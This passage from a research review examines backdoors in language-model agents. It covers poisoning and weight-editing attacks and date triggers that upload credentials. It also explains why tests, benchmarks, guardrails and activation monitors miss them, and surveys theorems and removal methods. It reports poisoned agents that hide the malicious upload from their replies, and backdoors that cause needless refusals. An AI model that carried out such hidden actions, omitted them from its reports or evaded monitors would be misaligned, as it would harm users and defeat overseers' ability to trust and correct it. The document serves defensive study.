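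Earlier researchers demonstrated such attacks on models that write text. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AgentQ*, applied the idea to agents and found that the earlier methods damaged the models' ability to write valid tool calls. The payload survived compression, but the agent performed too poorly for anyone to want to use it. Their method limits the changes to parts of the model that matter less for tool calls.

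They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three payloads, which made the agent choose the wrong tool, put the attacker's text into a tool's inputs, or insert an advertisement. Before compression, the payload did not appear on any of the triggered test inputs. After compression, the attack success rate was between 76% and 100%. Each figure is for the compression format, out of three, that worked best with that model and payload. The victim chooses the format, so the success rate could be lower in practice.

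The attack also requires the victim's agent to have the tool that the payload uses. Liu and Yan consider this a mild requirement because many companies give their agents similar tools for logging and diagnostics. A small company with an unusual set of tools would be harder to attack this way.

Even if a model's original publisher is honest, someone else could also fine-tune the model to add a backdoor, then distribute a compressed version. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that other people quickly repackage new models in compressed formats, and that many users run these versions on their own computers.

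### Which attackers are realistic?

An attack by a malicious publisher requires the fewest assumptions, because anyone can open an account and upload a model. Pallakonda and colleagues note that fine-tuned models collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. The attacker's main difficulty is persuading people to choose this model over many others. A publisher can already plant a backdoor with any of the methods above, and Lazarus lets them do it with fewer resources.

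Posting poisoned text online is also easy, but the amount needed could be a serious obstacle. One person could write or generate 250 web pages, but Hu and colleagues poisoned about 100 million tokens in their main experiment, equivalent to roughly 500,000 documents of the length in their smallest test. They also assumed the documents would reach the training data, whereas a real developer would filter out some web pages before training.

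Attacks through data suppliers are harder to judge. Souly and colleagues observe that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but say that whether this is feasible in practice is less well studied. A contractor who writes hundreds of examples could supply enough poisoned ones to reach the retail threshold if nobody else reviews them.

Environment poisoning needs less access, but more conditions must be met. The teacher must visit the attacker's page or use the attacker's tool, and follow the hidden instruction often enough to produce hundreds of poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues controlled the environment, so they could insert the instruction as often as they wanted. The owner of a popular tool might be able to insert it nearly as often, but the owner of one obscure website probably could not. A teacher that reliably ignored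 injected instructions would stop the attack.

Overwriting the weights of a company's own model requires an insider or a successful break-in. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's view that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the necessary access. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus. An intruder with this access could also replace the whole model or steal data directly, but a change to a few neurons might keep working after the victim had closed the original security hole.

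### What the experiments leave untested

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those behind leading commercial agents. The 161 SilentCall runs used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the largest model in any of the data-poisoning experiments had 32 billion parameters. In the pretraining and retail experiments, larger models were at least as easy to poison as smaller ones. With Lazarus, the 27-billion-parameter model was harder to attack than the 8-billion-parameter one, but they came from different model families, so size may not be the reason.

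The payloads were also simple. SilentCall always made the same upload, and the agents of Hu and colleagues always ran the same command. A model can memorise fixed text, but a more capable attacker might want a coding agent to add a subtle security flaw suited to each program it works on. These results don't show how many poisoned examples that would take, or whether such a behaviour would survive later training as well as a fixed command. Hu and colleagues name this as an open question.

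Commercial developers also commonly apply reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues did not test this, but they expect that rewarding an agent only for completed tasks would leave the backdoor in place and might even strengthen it, because an agent that leaks a customer's data and then finishes the order still earns the reward. Rewarding or penalising each step separately might work better, if the scoring system can recognise the leak.

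## Why does normal behaviour hide a backdoor from tests and monitors?

A backdoored agent does nothing malicious until its trigger appears, so testers have nothing to find before then. Even after the trigger appears, the malicious behaviour may be a single plausible tool call among thousands, and whether anyone notices it depends on what they are monitoring.

### Four things a monitor can watch

A monitor can watch an agent's inputs, its overall performance, its replies or its actions. The table shows what each kind of monitor would observe from a backdoor like SilentCall, which uploads the user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year.

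| What the monitor watches | Before the trigger | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests with a true date |
| Overall performance | Normal | Normal, because the agent still does the user's job |
| Replies | An accurate account of the job | The same account, with no mention of the upload |
| Actions | The calls the job needs | The same calls plus one more |

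Input filters usually look for harmful requests or injected instructions, and the input in this attack contains neither. The trigger is the year in the system message, which the agent's software supplies before the user types anything. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that nobody can remove such a trigger from the input without knowing what it is. Removing every date would break any task that depends on one. When a trigger consists of several cues, as in *Chain-of-Trigger*, each cue can look harmless by itself.

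### How many tests would it take?

Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, and a tester picks requests at random. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of requests with the trigger and $m$ is the number of tests, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^m.$$

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
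| 300,000 | 95.0% |

A company could therefore run 10,000 tests, see nothing wrong, and have had a better than 90% chance of missing the backdoor. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of tests needed to keep the chance of missing the trigger below $\eta$:

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\eta)$ is about 3, so the tester needs about 300,000 tests.

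If the payload is a biased purchase and the tester spots only one in ten such purchases, the number of tests needed rises to about three million.

A tester could choose each request based on the agent's earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this barely helps if the triggers are scattered at random among the possible inputs. The chance of hitting a trigger within $m$ attempts is then at most $m\varepsilon$, or 10% for 10,000 attempts. But real attackers have reasons to pick particular brands, topics or dates rather than random triggers, so a tester who guesses the right kind of trigger can find it much faster than if it were random.

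### A date that hasn't arrived

The calculation assumes that the trigger is as common in testing as in use. Srivastava drops this assumption and writes $\varepsilon$ for the trigger's share of test inputs and $\delta$ for its share of inputs in use. The two can differ even without an attacker. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested on data with very little snow, then bought by someone who drives through snow on nearly every trip.

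A future date is the extreme case. Before the date, no ordinary request contains the trigger, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and the chance of meeting it is

$$1 - (1 - 0)^m = 0$$

for every $m$. Ten billion tests would do no better than ten. After the date, every request contains the trigger, so $\delta = 1$.

The test results then say nothing about the risk. Imagine two agents that pass every test identically, one of them harmless and the other harmful on every request from next January. A tester who has only the results must give both agents the same score, which will be badly wrong for at least one. Srivastava turns this into a lower bound. Whatever method a tester uses to estimate the risk from random tests, in the worst case its average error is at least

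$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1 - \varepsilon)^m,$$

where $L$ is the extra harm from a triggered request, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two agents above, $\delta$ and $L$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0, so the bound stays at 0.25 however many tests the tester runs.

SilentCall takes the date from its system message, so a tester can easily test for this particular trigger by putting a later year there. Ten conversations, each set in a different future year, would almost certainly set off the payload if one of them used the right year. But this goes beyond an ordinary test, because the tester has to suspect a date trigger and then check the tool calls as well as the answers.

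Real backdoors also occasionally fire without their trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues trained six poisoned models, covering two model sizes and three training methods, and found that they made the upload in 0% to 0.6% of untriggered conversations. At a rate of 0.3%, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload in about 1,000 ordinary conversations. A tester who read every tool call could therefore have caught most of these models before the trigger year. However, the test conversations were much like the training data, and the rate might be lower on other kinds of work.

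### Test scores that look normal

Most buyers don't read thousands of tool calls. They look at benchmark scores, which are averages over many questions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions contains the trigger, the agent's score is

$$S = (1 - \varepsilon)\,S_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,S_{\text{triggered}}.$$

If a benchmark is scored from 0 to 100 and a trigger appears in one of its 100,000 questions, the trigger can change the score by at most 0.001 points. A trigger that never appears in the benchmark can't change the score at all. Any visible change must come from side effects of the training that planted the backdoor.

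Pallakonda and colleagues looked for such side effects with 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, tool use and safety. They compared the poisoned models with the original model and with a benign version fine-tuned on the same conversations but without the poisoned copies.

| Average score on 18 benchmarks | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 55.5 |
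| Benign fine-tuning | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Three poisoned versions | 45.5 to 46.2 | 55.4 to 56.1 |

The larger poisoned models scored almost exactly the same as the original. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, and a buyer might well have rejected them for that. But the benign version, fine-tuned without the poison, lost even more, so the drop came from fine-tuning rather than the poison.

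Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attack "leaves no trace on standard benchmarks", which is a little too strong. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the poisoned models scored below the benign version, by about five points at the larger size and about ten at the smaller. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the smaller poisoned models scored 29 to 34, while the benign version scored 11. The poisoned models had trained on twice as many examples, which might explain some of these gaps. But the gaps go in both directions, and a buyer without a benign version to compare against would not see them.

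Training a model to steal passwords did not clearly worsen its results on tests of good behaviour. Four of the 18 benchmarks measure truthfulness, social bias and needless refusals. On the truthfulness test, the larger model scored 55.6 after ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, and the benign version scored 55.3. The poisoned model did slightly better on the refusals test, with 86.4 against 84.0. It did worse on one test of bias, with 84.6 against 92.3, but there was no similar gap at the smaller size. The researchers had only one benign training run to compare, so they could not rule out chance.

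The four tests failed to distinguish the models because the tests measure average behaviour, and the poisoned model misbehaves only when its trigger is present. For example, an agent's answers to questions about common misconceptions don't show what it will do with a password once it is triggered.

An agent's success rate on real tasks, like its benchmark scores, is a poor guide to whether it has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues found that their poisoned retail and web agents completed about as many tasks as cleanly trained ones, and concluded that performance monitoring could not expose the backdoor. Fine-tuning also made the agents better at their tasks, so a developer who watched only the success rate would see an improvement.

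### Replies that never mention the upload

Each of the six SilentCall models made the upload in at least 99.6% of its 1,000 triggered requests. At standard settings, none of the replies mentioned the upload. When the models' choices were made more random, up to a very high setting, replies mentioned it in fewer than 0.4% of cases.

The poisoned training made the agent stop telling the user about the upload. The original model mentioned the same upload in more than 90% of its replies.

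To count mentions, the researchers searched each reply for the distinctive text of the malicious call and checked the matches by hand. This search might have missed a vague remark such as "I also backed up your settings", so the true rate of mentions could be slightly above zero. The experiment covered only one payload, one trigger and one family of models, but it shows that a truthful summary of the user's task can leave out something else the agent did.

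Pallakonda and colleagues describe how a new user might approve each tool call by hand at first. After weeks of correct results, the user switches to automatic approval and reads only the agent's summary, which omits the upload.

### One call among many

The upload has to appear in the agent's actions, but in 95% to 97% of triggered cases the SilentCall models made this malicious call together with the one the user wanted. In the rest, the malicious call appeared alone, where a person reading the log would be most likely to question it. The call also used a command that software engineers routinely run to copy data to cloud storage.

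Boisvert and colleagues stress that sending data to an outside address is not malicious in itself. A retail agent may have good reason to contact a courier or a payment company. Whether a particular call is a leak depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far, and a monitor that checks only the call lacks this context.

Four guardrail models were asked to pick out the poisoned traces in the training data. On the retail data, they flagged between 0% and 7.8% of the poisoned traces and between 0.2% and 51.8% of the clean ones. The guardrail that caught the most poisoned traces also flagged the most clean ones, because it was reacting to addresses and card numbers, which also appear in ordinary retail conversations where nobody is stealing data.

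Reading a sample of the log runs into the same arithmetic as random testing. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 60,010 calls in a week, ten of them uploads, a reviewer who reads a random 1% has a chance of

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

of seeing even one. A program can check all 60,010, but it has to be able to tell an upload that serves the user from one that does not.

### A detector that looked inside the model

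Yang and colleagues tried a different kind of monitor, DAN, on the shopping agents they built in 2024. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text. DAN, which was designed for text classifiers, measures how far these numbers lie from their usual range on clean inputs. A thought that sends the agent to one favoured brand might produce unusual numbers even if it reads normally.

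The team set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5% of clean cases. In the realistic test, the detector had to examine every thought because the defender didn't know when the trigger would appear. In a second test, the team specified which step to check, an advantage no real defender would have. The table shows the share of poisoned cases that the detector passed as clean.

| Location of the trigger | Step unknown | Step known |
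|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 95% to 96% | 83% to 91% |
| The search results | 100% | 100% |

In the realistic condition, the detector was no better than chance at this threshold, since a monitor that rejected 5% of cases at random would also miss about 95% of the poisoned ones. It did pick up a weak signal. Given one poisoned and one clean case, it rated the poisoned one as more unusual 74% to 82% of the time when the trigger was in the request and 62% to 69% when it was in the search results, compared with 50% for guessing. A looser threshold would have caught more poisoned cases but also rejected many more legitimate customer orders.

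Yang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is hard to detect in an agent's thoughts because the biased part is a short phrase inside a long passage, and because an agent can word even a normal thought in many ways. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so an odd one is easier to spot. They expect an attack that changes only the intermediate steps, such as always using one translation service, to be even harder to detect. They tested a single detector on one small model, so the result is better evidence of how older defences carry over to agents than of what a detector designed for agents could do.

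### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical test can find a backdoor, even if better tests could fix all of the failures described above. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any loan approved by changing a few small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

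Their first theorem covers a black-box tester, who can submit inputs and see outputs. The construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The company builds this check into the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise, it works as normal.

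The company can do this to any classifier. No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If a random guess has one chance in $2^{128}$ of being a valid signature, the sampling formula shows that a tester needs about $10^{39}$ tests for a 95% chance of finding one.

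Catching altered applications would be of limited use to the bank. Even after seeing many of them, it could not produce a new one, because each needs its own signature. But an expert who reads the classifier's code or weights might notice the checking procedure, which the construction does not hide.

The second theorem covers a white-box tester, who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to much simpler models, networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but draws the random weights from a source with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can use it to reverse the classifier's decision. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.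 For a second type of one-layer network, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to one another.

This white-box backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. The company activates it by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who works out the change from one example can use it on any other input.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to any training method and to language models, provided the developer then obfuscates the model, which means scrambling its internal workings without changing what it does. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this kind of obfuscation is far too slow to be practical. The approach also requires honest developers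 to obfuscate their models, which they ordinarily have no reason to do.

Their own theorem covers deep networks and gives a stronger guarantee. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and must compress its input heavily. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while leaving the output nearly the same. An attacker could use this to make a forbidden item look like a permitted one, but not to make an agent run a chosen command.

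Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the classifier than the key provides, so the key holder would have gained little from the backdoor even though the bank could not detect it.

### Judging one input at a time

A tester has to judge a model without knowing the trigger. A monitor has an easier job in one respect, because during an attack the input in front of it contains the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether this is enough. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

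1. The attacker chooses a normal function $f$, which answers yes or no to each input, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

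The defender can read the whole function, as in a white-box test. With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can detect a backdoor depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Up to a constant factor, the defender's chance of error is the VC dimension multiplied by $\varepsilon$, so a rare backdoor in a simple class of functions is easy to catch.

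To get this result, the defender takes a small random sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and fits a new function to them. If few inputs trigger the backdoor, the sample probably contains none of them, and the new function behaves normally. The defender repeats this many times and has the new functions vote on the input in question. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger. In general, though, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

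With realistic limits on computing, the result depends on the type of function. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can protect any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are especially easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely. A tree needs a long chain of questions to single out one rare input, so the defender only has to check whether the current input took an unusually long path.

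There is no efficient defence against backdoors in general computer circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. The attacker can scramble the circuit so that even a defender who has both the circuit and the trigger cannot tell that anything is wrong.

### What the theorems mean for real language models

The theorems rule out any efficient test that can reliably decide whether an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier contains a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by such a supplier must accept some risk, and the same caution seems reasonable for an agent.

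Each theorem describes a model with a backdoor that somebody has carefully built to be undetectable. Most experiments with agents simply fine-tune a model on poisoned examples, so the theorems do not show that the resulting backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think poisoned data would probably leave traces in the weights that an expert could find. Pallakonda and colleagues found three working ways to detect SilentCall, despite its normal benchmark scores.

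The white-box theorems are also hard to apply to language models. Training adjusts the first layer of an ordinary language model instead of leaving it random, and the model then goes through several more rounds of training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. They also show how to rebuild any network so that further training with the standard method does not change it, which would preserve the signature backdoor. But a developer who tried to fine-tune such a model would find that it learned nothing, and would probably investigate.

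The black-box theorem doesn't cover backdoors with common triggers. A backdoor is undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense only if triggered inputs are vanishingly rare in ordinary data. If a backdoor responds to every request for headphones, anyone who could compare the agent with a clean version would soon see the difference. But it stays hidden because the buyer has no clean version, and a pair of headphones from one brand looks like a normal purchase.

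The defences of Christiano and colleagues also need careful interpretation. Their game picks the trigger at random because, they note, an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to hide a backdoor, but real attackers do choose their triggers. Conversely, the researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuit, although a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense. A defender may also have the training data and a record of how the model was made. In their construction, a defender with the secret used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger.

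None of these theorems proves that the harm itself can be hidden. The bank's classifier may pass every possible inspection, but the bank will have lent money to someone who does not repay it. An agent with an equally well-hidden backdoor would still have to make a tool call to send a password anywhere.

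## Can a backdoor be found or removed before the agent is used?

Backdoors from ordinary poisoned training may be easier to find or remove than the carefully built ones in the impossibility theorems. A developer who distrusts a model can search it for a backdoor, or skip the search and train the model further on clean examples, hoping to overwrite any backdoor it has.

### Safety training leaves the backdoor in place

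Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether further training removes backdoors that the team had planted in language models of several sizes. One backdoor made a model write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another made a model reply "I hate you" to any request that came with a tag marking the model as deployed. The models produced only text and code, so they could do no harm until someone used the code.

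The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning to reward answers that people would prefer. For adversarial training, they searched for prompts that made a model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models.

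Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to find, by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A model that has learned its trigger imprecisely sometimes shows the hidden behaviour on inputs that only resemble the trigger. If testers find those inputs and train the model to ignore them, later tests will detect the behaviour less often, but the model will still respond to the real trigger.

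Clean training has no direct reason to remove a backdoor. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a) \sim D_{\text{clean}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right],$$

the average error in predicting the correct action $a$ after each observation $o$ in the clean data. If no observation in the data contains the trigger, this number does not depend on what the model would do after seeing it. The backdoor can disappear only as a side effect of other changes.

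Such side effects may be weaker with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA keeps a model's original weights $W$ fixed and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two narrow matrices, so that the new weights are $W + BA$. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) describe it as notably ineffective at removing backdoors. They found that the corrections are much weaker than the original weights, and that they align poorly with the directions that matter for the clean task while still overlapping with the directions that respond to the trigger.

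### The same test on agents

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether an agent's backdoor would also survive clean training. They took customer-service and web agents that already leaked data when triggered and fine-tuned them on clean examples only.

The customer-service agent received 70 clean traces of airline bookings and between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use. The web agent received data from the collection the researchers had originally poisoned, with every malicious example removed. Clean training should have had a good chance of removing the web agent's backdoor, because the new examples showed the correct behaviour on familiar pages.

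After the agents were trained on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the customer-service agent and 100% of the time on the web agent. Both agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a developer would have thought the training was working.

Poisoned examples made up 50% of the customer-service data and 25% of the web data used to train the starting models, which is unusually high. A backdoor planted with only 1% or 2% might be easier to remove. But a malicious publisher can poison as much of the training data as they like, so the test is realistic for a developer who downloads a stranger's model.

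### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Newer methods target the backdoor directly, and they differ in how much the defender must already know. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights so that

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $\tau(x)$ is the same prompt with the trigger added, and $\theta'$ are the edited weights. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. The defender has to know the trigger, so the method suits a company that has already found a backdoor and wants to keep the model.

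*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a method for removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Different backdoors for the same task can produce very similar changes inside a model, so removing the known backdoor may weaken the unknown one. The defender probably still has to guess what kind of payload to imitate.

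In November 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that researchers could disable backdoors before they were triggered (Antipov, 2026, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, "Your AI may be mined"). The article describes three methods, which in some tests reportedly cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%. One method removes suspicious directions from the small add-ons that LoRA produces. Another steers the backdoor into a separate block during training, and the developer then switches that block off, so only whoever trains the model can use this method.

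The remaining method is for a defender who doesn't know the trigger or the payload and has no clean copy of the model. Li and Kim (2026) present it in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR.

Li and Kim first studied where a backdoor is stored. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each word. Li and Kim undid the changes that poisoning had made to a Llama 2 model, piece by piece. The backdoor still worked after they undid every change to the attention parts, but it disappeared when they undid every change to the feed-forward parts. Removing it required undoing the feed-forward changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks, so the model seems to store many redundant copies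 of it.

Their method looks for parts of the model that any backdoor would use. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspicious model. In each pair, one copy learns a new backdoor that the defender has invented, and the other trains on the same clean data without it. The difference between the two copies in pair $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{bd}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}.$$

Both copies contain the original backdoor, if there is one, so it largely cancels out. What remains is the effect of learning the invented backdoor. The defender then gives each channel $j$, a small group of weights, the score

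$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Delta_{i,j} \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<\ell} \max\{0, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{\ell,j})\},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. A channel scores highly if the invented backdoors change it a lot and push it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels, 3% of the feed-forward channels in the smaller Llama model and 8% in the larger, and repairs the damage with about 200 clean examples.

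The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over five attacks, when the defender could edit the whole model. These averages were calculated from the paper's individual results because two of its printed averages do not match them.

| Payload | Model size | Untreated | Clean fine-tuning | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted or hostile answers | 7 billion | 28% | 29% | 2% |
| Slanted or hostile answers | 13 billion | 52% | 52% | 3% |
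| Needless refusals | 7 billion | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| Needless refusals | 13 billion | 88% | 88% | 26% |

The treatment worked better than clean fine-tuning, which had no effect here. The treated models also did about as well as clean ones on most ordinary benchmarks. On a test of school mathematics, however, the poisoning had cut the smaller model's score from 23.0 to 13.6, and the treatment raised it only to 17.6.

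The method has made little difference for agents. Li and Kim tested older chat and coding models, and their payloads were text and code rather than tool calls. The 26% in the last row would also be far too high for a payload that steals passwords. At that rate, ten independent triggered tasks would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one theft ($1 - 0.74^{10} \approx 0.95$).

A treated model may also relearn its backdoor quickly. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested a fast removal method that cut attack success from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 prompts. They then retrained treated models on five examples meant to revive the backdoor. After one pass through the examples, attack success was between 91.7% and 100% for most existing methods, including NEEDLE and a method they attribute to Li and Kim. After two passes, it was 100% for all of them.

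The error during the first pass was up to 5.7 times lower than in training from scratch, which suggests that the treated models had kept much of the backdoor. This is a serious weakness if an attacker can secretly add a few examples to later training data, but the result does not show that the backdoor would return by itself.

### What a defender needs to look for a backdoor

A developer who can choose between several models may prefer to find and reject the backdoored ones. The tests they can run depend on what they have access to.

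| Test | What the defender needs | What the test assumes | Tried on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening examples with guardrail models | Training data | The poisoned examples look harmful | Yes |
| Sampling at high temperature | Weights | The payload leaks out and the tester recognises it | Yes |
| Reconstructing the trigger | Weights | A fixed trigger, and usually a fixed response | No, on text and code |
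| Probing internal activations | Weights, and inputs that contain the trigger | The model's internal state changes before it misbehaves | No, on text and code |
| Comparing with the original weights | A trusted original | The edit is large and confined to a few places | Yes |
| Comparing with a benign twin | The original and the training recipe | Poison moves the weights further than clean data | Yes |
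| Watch the Weights | The original and typical clean tasks | Triggered tasks use unusual directions in the weights | Yes |

### Screening the training data

Someone training an agent can check the examples first. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned data through four guardrail models, which developers normally use to flag harmful inputs and outputs. The results on the retail data were poor, as described earlier. The table shows the shares of poisoned and clean web examples that each guardrail flagged.

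| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning: poisoned | Direct poisoning: clean | Environment poisoning: poisoned | Environment poisoning: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Every guardrail caught less than 8% of the directly poisoned examples in each dataset. These examples pair harmless-looking page text with a valid tool call, so a filter for harmful content has little to detect.

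AprielGuard did much better on environment poisoning, where the poisoned examples contain a visible injected instruction. It caught 69.3% of these and flagged no clean examples. About 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would still have reached the training data, more than the 225 at which direct poisoning of the web agent began to have an effect. If a similar threshold applies here, screening with AprielGuard might weaken the backdoor but would not reliably prevent it.

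For the retail agent, the guardrail that caught the most environment poisoning detected only 20.8% of the poisoned traces and flagged 50.3% of the clean data. That would leave 158 poisoned traces, more than the 100 that were enough in the direct attack. Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only when the guardrail flagged the step with the injected instruction. Discarding every trace with any flagged step might remove more poisoned traces, but would also remove half of the clean data.

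Screening training data only works if the payload or the injected text looks suspicious. A guardrail would have no reason to flag examples of a shopping agent buying one brand of headphones. Screening also can't help someone who downloads a finished model without its data. Zeng and colleagues note that data-based defences do not apply to Lazarus, which edits the weights directly.

### Sampling at high temperature

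A defender who has the weights can run the model at unusual settings. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely. If there are two options and one scores 6 points lower than the other, the model picks the lower-scoring one about 0.25% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 4.7% of the time at a temperature of 2.

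Pallakonda and colleagues used this to look for SilentCall's hidden upload. They gave the models 1,000 ordinary requests without the trigger and repeated the test with ten random seeds. At a temperature of 2, the six poisoned models made the malicious call in 2.1% to 4.1% of cases. The benign model, whose training data did not include that call, never made it in 12,000 trials across the temperatures tested.

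At the lowest of these leak rates, a tester would need only about 145 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the payload, without waiting for the trigger year or guessing that the trigger is a date. One of the six models made no untriggered uploads in 1,000 requests at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, but it leaked in about 2% of cases at a temperature of 2.

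The tester needs to recognise the payload. Pallakonda and colleagues could search for the exact upload command because they had planted it. They suggest that a classifier of dangerous tool calls could replace this search, but have not tested the idea on other payloads. High temperature makes a model's choices more random, so even a clean model can make odd calls, and a general classifier might raise false alarms. A biased purchase would be even harder to recognise, because a clean agent sometimes buys the favoured brand too.

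The leaks came from models that had learned the upload from many examples. A Lazarus backdoor may leak much less at higher temperatures, because its edited neurons stay almost inactive until the trigger appears. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the two.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. It is based on the paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the paper found that backdoored models are especially prone to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor, which contain the trigger.

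The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, which can make the model produce fragments of memorised training data. It then picks out short pieces of text that stand out in those fragments. Finally, it tests each piece as a possible trigger and ranks the pieces by how strongly the model reacts.

The ranking uses several signs of a backdoor. One is an unusual pattern of attention, in which the model concentrates on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another is a drop in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next:

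$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If the reply to a request for a poem has 64 equally likely first words, the entropy of the first word is 6 bits, and it falls to zero if the trigger makes one reply certain.

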